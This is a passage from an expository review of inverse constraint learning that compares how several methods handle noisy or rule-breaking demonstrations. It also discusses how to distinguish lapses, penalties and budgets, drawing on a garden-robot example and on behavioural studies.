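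Standard methods can struggle even when human demonstrations contain no violations. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 such demonstrations for each of four simulated driving and navigation tasks. In a task that requires reaching goals while avoiding hazards, ICRL with its original settings and VICRL both had an average cost of about 63 per episode, while agents trained with no constraint, using the same kind of reinforcement learning algorithm, had costs of 57 to 61. In another task, where the agent has to stay within boundaries, VICRL cut the cost from about 409 to 5. A test with human violations would therefore need a violation-free baseline for each task, because on the hazard task the methods hadn't learned the rule even from clean demonstrations.

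## Which methods tolerate noisy or rule-breaking demonstrations?

A method can keep a rule that some demonstration breaks only if it has an explanation for the violation. The wind may have pushed the demonstrator, the demonstrator may have thought the violation worthwhile, or the sensor may have recorded the wrong position. Methods that tolerate bad demonstrations usually assume one of these explanations, and a violation with a different cause can still mislead them.

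### Blown into the flower bed

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, place the error in the world. They use the chance constraint on single steps described earlier, which judges the action and ignores the outcome. It permits action $a$ in state $s$ if, for every forbidden state $x$,

$$P(x\mid s,a)\le\psi(x).$$

A threshold $\psi(x)$ of 0 bans every step that could lead to $x$, and a threshold of 1 switches the constraint off. The algorithm works out the threshold from the recordings $D$:

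$$\psi(x)=\max\Big\{\max_{(s,a)\in D}P(x\mid s,a),\;\; \max_{s}\,\min_{a}P(x\mid s,a)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the largest risk of reaching $x$ that any demonstrator took. The second term is a floor. For each state that can lead to $x$, it finds the action with the least risk, and then takes the largest of these risks. Without it, the rule could forbid every action in some states.

Suppose a robot walks along a path beside the flower bed on a windy day. A step along the far side has a 2% chance of landing it in the bed, and a step along the near edge has a 10% chance. If the robot aims for the bed, it gets there 90% of the time.

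| Riskiest step in the recordings | Learned threshold | Steps the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| Far side | 2% | Far side |
| Near edge | 10% | Far side, near edge |
| Into the bed on purpose | 90% | All three |

The threshold stays at 2% even if gusts blow a robot from the far side into the bed ten times, whereas Scobee and Sastry's search would drop the ban after the first time. But a single deliberate step into the bed raises the threshold to 90%, which removes the ban. One careless robot on the near edge sets the threshold at 10% for every robot.

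The algorithm always takes the lowest threshold that permits the recordings, because a lower threshold leaves the demonstrator fewer alternatives and can only make the recorded choices more probable. If every demonstrator complies, the riskiest recorded step cannot exceed the true threshold, so any error in the learned threshold makes it too strict, unless the floor lies above the true value. For example, a robot that would accept a 15% risk but never encounters one between 10% and 15% looks the same as a robot that accepts only 10%.

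To choose which states to forbid, the algorithm uses the causal-entropy model of the demonstrator, as Baert and colleagues do, and computes a ratio $F$ for each candidate. $F$ measures how much of the demonstrator's freedom under the current rules would remain if the candidate were added. Adding the candidate makes each recording from the same starting point $1/F$ times as probable, so the algorithm picks the candidate with the smallest $F$. In the garden without wind, banning the bed gives $F=8.39/28.47\approx0.29$, which gives the 3.4-fold improvement per recording from the earlier example. One backward pass through the task computes $F$ for all the candidates, so allowing for chance does not increase the order of the computing time.

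McPherson and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The robot chose among eight directions, but 10% of the time it moved in one of the seven it had not chosen. The first five constraints the algorithm added were correct. The sixth was false. It lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and the true constraints the algorithm had not yet found lay outside that area.

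This is good evidence that the method finds forbidden cells despite slips, but weak evidence that it measures tolerance for risk. The researchers fixed the threshold at 0.25 for every true and candidate state. On this grid, a robot that aims at a neighbouring cell reaches it 90% of the time, and one that aims elsewhere slips into it about 1.4% of the time. Any threshold between these rates gives the same rule, so the test could not distinguish a robot that tolerates a 5% risk from one that tolerates 50%.

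The noise model also assumes that demonstrators know the true risks. If a person thinks the near edge carries a 2% risk when the true risk is 10%, the algorithm infers that the person accepts a 10% risk. McPherson and colleagues list modelling such misjudgements as future work.

### Violations at a price

A demonstrator who steps into the bed on purpose needs a different model. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduces Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL), which infers a probability for each possible set $C$ of forbidden states and penalty $\lambda$, instead of a single best set. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the likelihood of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps under the causal-entropy model, with the penalty applied to forbidden steps. The posterior, the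 probability of a pair $(C,\lambda)$ after seeing the recordings, is proportional to this likelihood times the prior, the probability the observer gave the pair beforehand. Because the likelihood is a product over single steps, the method can also learn from fragments of trajectories.

The tolerance depends on the penalty being finite. The survey writes the penalty as $\lambda$ times the logarithm of an indicator that is 1 for a permitted step and 0 for a forbidden one. Taken literally, this formula would still let one violation rule out the constraint, whatever the value of $\lambda$, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each violation.

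Suppose the demonstrator in the garden goes around the bed in nine recordings and crosses it in one. For each penalty, the table shows how probable these ten recordings are under a rule with that penalty, compared with no rule.

| Penalty for crossing | Probability of the recordings, relative to no rule |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 point | 135 |
| 3 points | 3,300 |
| 10 points | 9 |
| Unlimited (a strict ban) | 0 |

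The one crossing that ruled out a strict ban is consistent with a penalty of about 3 points. Even a penalty of 10 fits the recordings better than no rule.

With many states there are too many sets to list, so BICRL draws samples from the posterior. Papadimitriou and Brown write out a sampling procedure of this kind, with an on-off switch and a penalty for each feature that might be a constraint:

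1. Pick a feature at random.
2. Either flip its switch or add a small random number to its penalty.
3. Compute the likelihood under the changed rule.
4. If the likelihood went up, keep the change. If it went down, keep the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
5. Repeat many times.

Suppose the sampler is at "bed forbidden, penalty 3". Switching the ban off would make the recordings 3,300 times less probable, so the sampler accepts that proposal about once in 3,300 attempts. Raising the penalty to 3.5 would lower the likelihood only slightly, so the sampler accepts that proposal 93% of the time. Over a long run, the share of samples with the ban on approaches the ban's posterior probability.

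The survey describes two ways to reduce the posterior to one answer, which are taking the most probable pair of constraint set and penalty or averaging over the posterior. The average keeps some information that a greedy search discards. If the prior gave a cell even odds of being constrained and the demonstrators never had a reason to enter it, its probability stays near 50%, reflecting how little the recordings show about it.

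The average penalty is less reliable when none of the recordings contains a violation. Ten recordings that all avoid the bed are almost equally probable with a penalty of 10 points and with one of 1,000. If the prior is flat up to a ceiling, the average penalty is then about half of whatever ceiling the researcher chose. Occasional violations narrow the range of plausible penalties, so a demonstrator who sometimes breaks the rule reveals more about the penalty than one who never does.

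The method's robustness does not come from its Bayesian part. In the garden, a penalty of $w$ points has the same effect as the smoothed score $\phi=e^{-w}$ in ICRL's likelihood, so the best-fitting penalty also weakens as violations become more common. Once about 47% of the recordings cross the bed, it drops below the 1 point that a crossing gains, and a reward-maximising robot that relies on it will cross every time. A posterior over constraints shows how uncertain the estimate is, but if the violations are systematic, it narrows around the wrong value as the number of recordings grows.

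Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods, led to safer policies, and can learn from suboptimal demonstrations. Suboptimal demonstrations differ from the contaminated recordings in the 2022 benchmark, because a suboptimal demonstrator may be slow and still obey every rule. The survey notes that researchers have validated the method mainly on discrete state spaces, because sampling constraint sets over a continuous space is intractable.

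BICRL uses one penalty for all forbidden states, so it can't fit people who often cross the flower bed but never walk into the road. Papadimitriou and Brown give each feature its own penalty. In one of their simulated tasks, the true penalties were 10 and 100 points. They compute the likelihood from a user's ranking of groups of demonstrations, so they don't have to solve the task again for every proposed rule.

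### Errors in the recording

A demonstrator may follow the rule exactly and still appear to break it because a sensor is slightly off. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) assumes a robot with known linear dynamics, a known quadratic cost for straying from a target path, and unknown straight-line limits on where it may go. The method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that the best solution to such a problem satisfies.

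For example, a robot on a line has cost $(x-5)^2$ at position $x$, which is lowest at 5, but the robot stops at 3. The slope of the cost there is $-4$, so without a limit the robot would keep moving. The limit must be pushing back with a force of $\lambda=4$, and it can push only if the robot is touching it, so the limit is at $d=3$.

Noisy recordings never satisfy these equations exactly, so Papadimitriou and Li minimise the amount by which they fail, which they call the KKT residual. In a simplified version for recorded positions $x_i$, with one force shared by all recordings, the problem is

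$$\min_{d,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\sum_i\big(2(x_i-5)+\lambda\big)^2+\sum_i\big(\lambda(x_i-d)\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i\le d\ \text{ for all } i.$$

The first sum measures how badly the forces balance. The second grows if the limit pushes on a robot that is not touching it. Finding $\lambda$ with $d$ fixed is a least-squares problem, as is finding $d$ with $\lambda$ fixed, so the algorithm alternates between the two. It converges, but possibly to a solution that is only locally stable. When the number of limits is unknown, the algorithm adds them one at a time until the residual stops falling noticeably.

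Every recorded position must still satisfy $x_i\le d$. If sensor noise turns three visits to position 3 into readings of 2.98, 3.01 and 3.03, the inferred limit is 3.03. This error is small, but the limit is too lax whenever the largest reading is too high, and more recordings make an extreme reading more likely.

A real violation does far more damage. If nine robots stop at 3 and one goes on to 4.5, the inferred limit moves to 4.5. The residual rises from 0 to about 100, so a researcher who checked it would know something doesn't fit, but the method cannot identify which recording caused the problem.

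Papadimitriou and Li tested the method on a simulated vehicle with two limits and eight time steps, using 1 or 10 demonstrations and repeating each test 10 times. In the noisy version, they added errors distributed as $\mathcal{N}(0,0.005)$ to the recorded positions, on a course about four units long. With ten demonstrations, the method correctly identified much more of the safe region than a 2020 method by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, which marks out rectangles around the recorded trajectories, and it wrongly labelled about the same share of the forbidden region as safe. With a single noisy demonstration, the method sometimes got one of the two limits wrong.

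A second test used a simulated robot arm that had to keep to $x\ge0.9$ and $y\le1.1$. The physics simulator differed slightly from the simple model the method assumed, so the recorded movements were no longer optimal. The method still estimated the limits well, even from one demonstration. In both tests the demonstrations were meant to obey the limits and any errors were small, so the results provide little evidence about people who exceed a limit because it benefits them.

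Sensor noise also causes trouble in the reverse problem, where the limits are known and the reward is not. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) study this problem in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*. It matters for constraint inference because a researcher who needs the demonstrator's reward may first have to estimate it from behaviour already shaped by other, known limits.

Under the KKT conditions, a limit can affect the robot's motion only when the robot is exactly at that limit, and a noisy reading has zero probability of falling exactly there. The standard method therefore treats every limit as inactive and attributes all of the robot's behavior to its preferences. A simple fix is to treat readings past the limit as if they were on it, but this ignores the readings that fell just inside.

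Rickenbach and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it, averaged over the noise. If $\mu$ is the average reading's distance past the limit and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in that direction, the penalty grows with

$$\Psi(\mu,\sigma)=\sigma\,p\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\mu\,P\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $p$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $P$ its cumulative probability. The slope of this function is $P(\mu/\sigma)$. A limit therefore pushes at half strength when the average reading is exactly on the line, at 16% when it is one $\sigma$ inside, and at about 2% when it is two $\sigma$ inside. The user doesn't have to choose the amount of softening, because it follows from the size of the noise.

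The tests compared the three approaches on a mass on a spring, an inverted pendulum and a small model car. Each test used ten demonstrations and ten repetitions, and the noise on the control inputs was 5% or 10% of their average size. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights of the robot's goals. The true weights lay between 3 and 10.

| System | Noise | Standard KKT method | Simple repair | Averaged penalty |
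|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Spring | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Car | 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Car | 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

With almost no noise, all three methods had errors of 0.01 or less. The standard method's errors on the car are far larger than the weights themselves, so ignoring a limit that shaped the behaviour can make an estimated reward useless. On the spring, the simple repair did slightly better than the averaged penalty, but the difference was smaller than the variation between repetitions. The averaged penalty also tolerated an assumed car length that was wrong by up to 5%, with an error of 0.94 at the higher noise level.

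The noise in these tests has an average of zero and is independent from one moment to the next, so averaging ten recordings removes much of it. If a driver always exceeds the limit by 5%, the average will also be 5% too high, however many recordings of that driver are included.

### Learning to behave without learning the rule

Papadopoulos and Vouros designed the SafeQIL algorithm to make the demonstrated trajectories probable while allowing some unfamiliar steps, rather than to recover the constraint.

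A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent's reward in that state is then a mixture of the task reward $r$ and a safety term:

$$R=\phi(s)\,r+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

If a step earns 1 point, a state that looks 90% familiar is worth 0.89, one that looks 50% familiar is worth 0.15, and one that looks 10% familiar is worth −1.97. The algorithm trades caution against reward this way, so a path through less familiar states can still be worthwhile if it is short and leads back to familiar ones.

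The algorithm also adds a training penalty when it values an unfamiliar step above the nearest demonstrated one. The penalty is proportional to how unfamiliar the state is. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, but the surrounding text makes clear that the closest state is meant.) Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that unfamiliar steps are never worth more than demonstrated ones if familiarity is a yes-or-no judgement, but they note that the proof fails for probabilities, which the algorithm uses.

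The table compares SafeQIL with an agent that ignored the constraints and with VICRL, the benchmark's own method. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost per episode. The results for each task are averages over three training runs.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
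| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent on every task, and a higher reward than VICRL on the two hardest ones. But its costs were still well above zero, and its average reward on those two tasks was negative, while the human demonstrators completed the tasks without any violations. The results also varied a lot. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, slightly more than its average cost.

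The ceiling's contribution is unclear. When the researchers removed it on the hazard task, the average cost fell from 34 to 29 and the reward fell from 5.3 to 4.3, while the spread between runs rose from about 3 to 14. They conclude that the ceiling makes training more consistent, but this is tentative because they ran each version only three times.

The demonstrations contained no violations, so the experiments don't show how SafeQIL handles demonstrators who break the rules. Its design suggests that it would handle them poorly, since it would treat a forbidden state as safe if demonstrators visited it. It would also learn to favor a shortcut through that state, because one part of the loss trains the value estimates directly on the demonstrated steps, using the full task reward even in doubtful states.

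### Is there a guarantee against a known share of bad demonstrations?

None of these methods guarantees that the learned constraint will be within a certain distance of the true one if, say, at most 10% of the demonstrations break the rule. The convergence proof of Papadimitriou and Li concerns the optimisation, and the main theorem of Rickenbach and colleagues shows that their penalty gives the same answer as the standard method when the demonstrations are optimal.

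The confidence level in Subramanian and colleagues' method protects against having too few demonstrations, not against bad ones. In the survey's formula, a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, describes how likely a trajectory is to be allowed, and the method uses a cautious value from its low end. With a mean of 0.9 and a confidence level of 90%, that value is about 0.77 if the distribution's parameters are 9 and 1, and 0.86 if they are 90 and 10, as they might be after more data. The method therefore becomes less cautious as demonstrations accumulate, even if a steady share of them break the rule.

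A user could add tolerance by hand, for example by letting the strict search adopt any ban that at most one recording in ten breaks. The search would then keep the ban on the flower bed despite a single crossing. But a robot that obeys this ban takes the long detour on only 12% of its trips, so in about two thirds of sets of ten recordings, the detour will appear at most once. The search could then treat a legitimate detour as a violation and forbid an allowed route. A guarantee would therefore need a limit on the number of bad demonstrations and an assumption about how they differ from rare but legitimate ones.

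## Is an occasional violation a slip or a sign of a soft rule?

Suppose a demonstrator makes 100 trips through the garden and crosses the flower bed on 5 of them. Crossing may sometimes have been worth the trouble it caused, the rule may allow a few crossings, or the demonstrator may have forgotten the rule. The right constraint to infer is different in each case. The same problem arises wherever demonstrators occasionally break a rule.

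### Three readings of five crossings

The routes earn the same points as before (3 across the bed, 2 round it and 0 for the long detour), and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational.

If we treat the rule as a penalty, each crossing subtracts a fixed number of points from the reward. A penalty of 3.82 points lowers the share of trips that cross the bed from 71% to 5%.

Under the budget reading, the demonstrator may cross 0.05 times per trip on average and uses the whole allowance, which also gives 5%.

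If the violations are lapses, the rule is a ban, but the demonstrator forgets it on 7.1% of trips and then chooses as if the bed were open. The demonstrator crosses the bed on 71% of those trips, so the share of all trips that cross it is 0.071 × 0.71, again about 5%.

The other two routes don't help to separate the readings. None of the readings changes the relative appeal of the path round the bed and the long detour, so all three predict that 84% of trips go round and 11% take the detour. The 100 recordings are therefore equally probable under all three, and so are the next 10,000 if the reward stays the same. This means that the recordings can't be used to identify which kind of rule the demonstrator has. The 100 recordings are still overwhelming evidence for some kind of rule, because each reading makes them more than $10^{42}$ times as probable as they would be if the demonstrator had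 no rule.

The order of the trips could still reveal a budget. If the demonstrator kept a tally and crossed on exactly one trip in every 20, each block of 100 trips would contain exactly 5 crossings. Independent choices at a 5% rate produce exactly 5 only 18% of the time, so several such blocks in a row would be evidence of a budget. A demonstrator who meets the budget by choosing at random leaves no such pattern.

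### Changing the temptation

The readings separate when the reward for crossing changes. Let $R$ be that reward, $w$ the penalty, $\beta$ the budget and $q$ the share of trips on which the demonstrator forgets. The other two routes contribute $e^2+e^0\approx 8.39$, so the predicted shares of crossings are

$$\text{penalty: }\frac{e^{R-w}}{e^{R-w}+8.39},\qquad \text{budget: }\min\!\Big(\beta,\frac{e^{R}}{e^{R}+8.39}\Big),\qquad \text{lapse: }q\,\frac{e^{R}}{e^{R}+8.39}.$$

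The table keeps $w=3.82$, $\beta=0.05$ and $q=0.071$.

| Reward for crossing | Penalty | Budget | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 3 (the original trips) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 28% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 89% | 5% | 7.1% |

With a reward of 5, a demonstrator who weighs crossings against a fixed penalty crosses more than five times as often as before. A demonstrator with a budget still crosses on 5% of trips, whatever the reward, and one who sometimes forgets the ban never crosses on more than 7.1%, because they don't cross when they remember it. A hundred trips at the higher reward would therefore be enough to distinguish a penalty from the other two explanations, which no number of extra trips at the original reward could do. Someone collecting demonstrations should vary the gain from breaking the rule, and not only record more trips.

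Telling a budget from lapses is much harder. Distinguishing 5% from 6.7% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 trips, even if the observer knows both rates exactly. But after 5 crossings in 100 trips, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 2% and 11%. The table shows a larger gap when the reward is lowered to 0 (5% against 0.8%), but that relies on the Boltzmann model. A demonstrator who maximises reward within a budget would stop crossing as soon as going round gave more reward.

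Adding a second flower bed to the same trip is a better test. If the demonstrator has one budget for the whole trip and the two beds are equally tempting, they must split it between the beds, and crossings of each bed fall to 2.5%. If the crossings are lapses or the rule carries a penalty, the rate for each bed stays at 5%. A reminder of the rule at the garden gate would also help identify lapses, because it should reduce them without affecting a penalty or a budget.

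How the observer changes the temptation matters, because fining people for each crossing to lower it can also change what they take the rule to be. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price* summarises an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and late collections went up. An observer who had fitted a model with a fixed penalty for lateness before the fine would have predicted that they would go down. Raising the benefit of breaking the rule, for example by recording people when they are in a hurry, is probably safer.

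### Do mistakes respond to rewards?

Treating a violation as a lapse assumes that the demonstrator forgets equally often whatever is at stake. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, tested a similar assumption in rats. The rats heard clicks or saw flashes for one second and earned water by going right if the rate was above 12.5 per second and left if it was below. They sometimes chose the wrong side even on easy trials. Researchers usually attribute such errors to inattention or clumsy movements.

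The team then changed the reward on the right only. Three rats got 36 microlitres of water there instead of 24, and three got 16. If the errors were clumsy movements made at a fixed rate, the error rate should not have changed, and if they came from inattention, it should have changed on both sides. The error rate changed only on fast streams, where right was the correct answer. It fell with the larger reward and rose with the smaller one. When a light showed the rats where the water was, they chose correctly about 99% of the time, so they were able to go to the correct side.

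Pisupati and colleagues conclude that the rats were exploring, trying the other option now and then because they were unsure what it was worth. The groups were small and the rats had no rule to break, but the result still complicates the temptation test. If a demonstrator crosses more often when the reward is larger, that counts against forgetting at a fixed rate, but it doesn't prove that the demonstrator is weighing the rule against the reward. The demonstrator may still be finding out which route is best.

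### Errors and violations in learner drivers

Research on driving distinguishes errors, which are unintentional departures from the norm, from violations, which are intentional. Much of it relies on questionnaires, which don't help an observer who has only recordings. In *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training*, de Winter, Wieringa and colleagues (2007) looked for the same distinction in recorded behaviour.

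The researchers used data from 520 learner drivers who had completed the same 15 simulator lessons at Dutch driving schools. The software logged 52 kinds of failure on 20 tasks. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for failures that tend to occur in the same people, to extract two groups. The first, which they called violations, consisted mostly of speeding, following too closely and rushing the clutch. The second, which they called errors, consisted mostly of drifting out of lane, stalling and choosing the wrong gear.

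Drivers who completed tasks faster committed more violations (a correlation of 0.71) and made slightly fewer errors (−0.24). Part of the first correlation is automatic, since many of the violations were speeding and faster drivers got through more tasks in the same time. The effect of practice is more convincing evidence that violations and errors differ. In a lane-keeping exercise where the computer set the speed, each doubling of practice time cut the error rate by roughly a quarter. In an exercise where learners repeatedly drove off and stopped at their own pace, they sped up with practice and rushed the clutch more often per minute.

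For constraint inference, this suggests comparing a demonstrator's early and late recordings. Crossings that die out with practice were probably mistakes, and those that persist or increase probably weren't. But the study did not measure intentions. The two factors explained only 11.9% of the variation in failures, and the researchers needed the earlier questionnaire results to interpret them.

The type of failure doesn't reliably show intention either. Approaching a red light too fast grouped with the errors, though it looks like a plain violation. The researchers think learners hadn't seen the light, because signals were hard to make out in the simulator and the projected mirror often hid them. Mattsson (2019), in *Network models of driver behavior*, classes following too closely as an error, whereas in the Dutch data it was among the clearest violations.

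Mattsson also objects to the distinction itself. Factor analysis groups failures that occur together, but this doesn't show that a separate psychological mechanism produces each group. A deliberate violation can also cause a slip, as when a driver speeds on purpose and therefore fails to notice something. A robot that hurries through the garden and stumbles into the bed has done both, and the two failures would need separate constraints, one on speed and one on entering the bed.

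### Clues in the recordings

An observer who can't change the reward has to look for other signs, such as where the crossings happen. Crossings scattered evenly over the bed suggest stumbles. If they are concentrated on the shortcut, the person may be ignoring the ban or may have forgotten it, since either would take the shortcut for the same reason.

The demonstrator's path after entering the bed can help distinguish a slip from a soft rule. A person who remembers the rule halfway across has a reason to leave by the nearest edge, while a person who has accepted a fixed penalty for entering may as well carry on to the other side. This evidence is weaker if the penalty grows with every step, because then a person who accepted the penalty also has a reason to leave quickly.

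Hesitation before a violation is another possible sign that it was deliberate. In *Taking the chance!* (Cubillos-Pinilla and Emmerling, 2022), 133 people dragged a ball to one of two coloured boxes under a rule that sometimes made them lose money. Of these, 52% tended to break the rule when that paid, and the rest tended to follow it even at a loss. The rule-breakers took longer and moved the mouse less directly when they broke the rule than when they followed it, mainly while they were planning the move. A slip shouldn't involve such planning. However, the experiment compared deliberate violations with compliance, not with slips, and most demonstration datasets would need to record pauses before a choice for this sign to be usable.

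Some people consistently break a rule more often than others, but that alone doesn't show whether they are slipping or treating the rule as soft. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same task twice, a month apart. Participants followed the rule in 60.8% of choices the first time and 62.2% the second, and individuals' tendencies were stable too. That fits a settled attitude to the rule, but forgetfulness may be just as stable. Checking what the frequent violators have in common is more informative. If they are also the people in the greatest hurry, their violations are more likely to be choices.

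Slips can also hide a willingness to break the rule. In the main experiments by Gächter and colleagues, participants moved a circle across a screen and were told to wait at a red light. Waiting cost them about half their earnings, and nobody would punish them for going. Of the 4,970 people who were not asked questions to check that they understood the payoffs, 70.0% waited, compared with 57.8% of the 2,762 who were. Some of the compliance in the first group was probably due to inattention, so a recording with no violations may come from a person who would have broken the rule if they had noticed that doing so paid more.

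### What the methods assume

Each of the main methods assumes a reason why the demonstrator crossed. In the garden, with the reward for crossing raised to 5, these assumptions lead to robots that behave very differently.

Scobee and Sastry's search drops the ban, so the robot crosses on 95% of trips. They recognise the problem and suggest that a softer version would help when nobody has labelled the recordings as successes or failures. McPherson and colleagues' method gives the same 95%, because a demonstrator who forgets the rule steps into the bed on purpose, and one such step removes the ban.

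Glazier and colleagues assume that violations reflect a penalty, as do Papadimitriou and Brown. If the demonstrator had a penalty in mind, the robot is right to cross the flower bed on 28% of its trips. If the crossings were lapses, the robot tramples the flowers that often because the demonstrator was forgetful on a few trips. A robot that maximises reward instead of sampling from a Boltzmann distribution never crosses at a reward of 5 and always crosses above 5.82.

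Gaurav and colleagues assume the budget reading, which they present partly as a way to cope with sensor noise and possible violations by demonstrators. This limits the damage, because the robot crosses on 5% of trips however tempting the bed becomes. But if the demonstrator's 5 crossings were mistakes, the method treats them as permission, and the robot will deliberately cross 50 times in 1,000 trips. If the demonstrator was instead weighing a penalty, the budget is too strict, since the demonstrator would now cross on 28% of trips.

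None of these methods includes a demonstrator who forgets. Adding one is not difficult. If $P(\xi\mid C)$ is the probability of trajectory $\xi$ under the ban and $P(\xi\mid\varnothing)$ its probability with no rule, the lapse reading gives

$$P(\xi)=(1-q)\,P(\xi\mid C)+q\,P(\xi\mid\varnothing).$$

A crossing now no longer rules out the ban, and the robot can leave out the second term when it acts, so that it never crosses. This is too strict unless the violations really were lapses. The observer also needs an independent estimate of how often the demonstrator forgets, because a large enough $q$ can account for almost any violations. If 40% of the recorded trips crossed the bed, the formula would still fit them with a total ban that the demonstrator forgets on 57% of trips.

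## What can be learned from people who share a rule but have different goals?

Raising the reward for crossing the flower bed helps to show what kind of rule a demonstrator has in mind. The temptation already varies across recordings of people with different goals, so nobody needs to intervene. These recordings also help to show how far a rule extends.

One person always walks from the garden gate to the shed, and the flower bed lies in the way. In the recordings they avoid the flower bed, the vegetable patch and the lawn behind the house, but only the detour round the bed is evidence of a ban, because they have no reason to enter the other two places. A second person walks from the gate to the tap. The vegetable patch lies on their shortest path, and they go round it, over the lawn. These recordings are evidence of a ban on the patch, and if the person complies with the rule, they also show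 that the lawn is open.

Kim and colleagues explain why a method given demonstrations of only one goal tends to infer that the lawn is forbidden too. Many methods train policies that keep some randomness, so the learned policy occasionally enters every reachable place. The constraint that best separates this policy from the demonstrator then forbids every place the demonstrator never entered.

### One constraint, with a weight for each task

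Their remedy is to learn a single constraint from several tasks at once. Each of the $K$ tasks has its own known reward $r^i$ and its own demonstrator $\pi_E^i$, while the cost function $c$ is the same for all of them:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda^i\big(J(\pi^i,c)-J(\pi_E^i,c)\big)-\big(J(\pi^i,r^i)-J(\pi_E^i,r^i)\big)\Big].$$

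The first difference is the learned policy's extra cost compared with the demonstrator, and the second is its extra reward. For one task, this is a rearranged form of the problem Hugessen and colleagues started from. The user must choose the set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate cost functions so that it includes the true one. The algorithm alternates between training one policy per task under the current constraint and picking the cost function that gives these policies the most cost relative to the demonstrators, summed over all the tasks. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the same game to find the constraint for its safety filter.

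Each task needs its own weight $\lambda^i$ because the penalty that enforces a budget changes with the reward. The delivery robot's penalty of 4/3 points per unit of energy has to rise to 2 when the fast route earns 12 points instead of 10, so no single correction to the reward works for both tasks. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that one shared penalty can fail in this way. Kim and colleagues point out that the proof does not apply to their method, which rescales the constraint for every task. They rescale it only when training the policies, because they found that weighting all the data equally worked well enough when updating the constraint.

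### Tests on a walking robot and in a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the game with one task at a time, on the simulated Ant robot. One rule capped the robot's speed at 0.75, and the other kept it on one side of a diagonal line. The demonstrators were agents trained with the true rule, and each dataset had 20 trajectories. The table compares the learned policies with the demonstrator, averaged over three training runs.

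| Rule | Method | Error in the learned rule | Reward | Cost under the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues, 1 round | 0.052 | 569 lower | 270 lower |
| Position | Kim and colleagues, 10 rounds | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Position | Adapted from Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | 385 lower | 1,958 higher |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues, 1 round | 0.249 | 12 lower | 244 higher |
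| Speed | Kim and colleagues, 10 rounds | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |
| Speed | Adapted from Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | 28 higher | 135 higher |

The near-perfect recovery depends on how little the method had to learn. Kim and colleagues gave it only the robot's speed or only its position, and restricted the candidates to linear functions of that input. They also compared it with a modified version of Chou and colleagues' method. They considered the original's random sampling infeasible for a robot with about 30 state variables and 1,000 steps per trajectory, so they replaced it with a policy search and estimated the constraint only once. The comparison mainly shows the value of repeating the policy search and constraint estimation.

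The multi-task test used a maze whose walls the robot could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The learner received demonstrations of all ten tasks, each with a different goal square in the right-hand column. After one round, the learned policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations. After more rounds, the learned constraint approximately reproduced the whole maze.

A network trained on a single task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs, by average or maximum, also failed, probably because each network forbids nearly everything off its own route. If only one demonstrator uses a corridor, only one network in ten permits it, so both the average and the maximum still mark it as a wall. When one network is trained on all the recordings, that demonstrator's trips count directly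 as evidence that the corridor is open.

The accurate map suggests that the constraint would work for new goals in the same maze, but the researchers measured performance only on the ten goals they had trained on.

### How many goals are enough?

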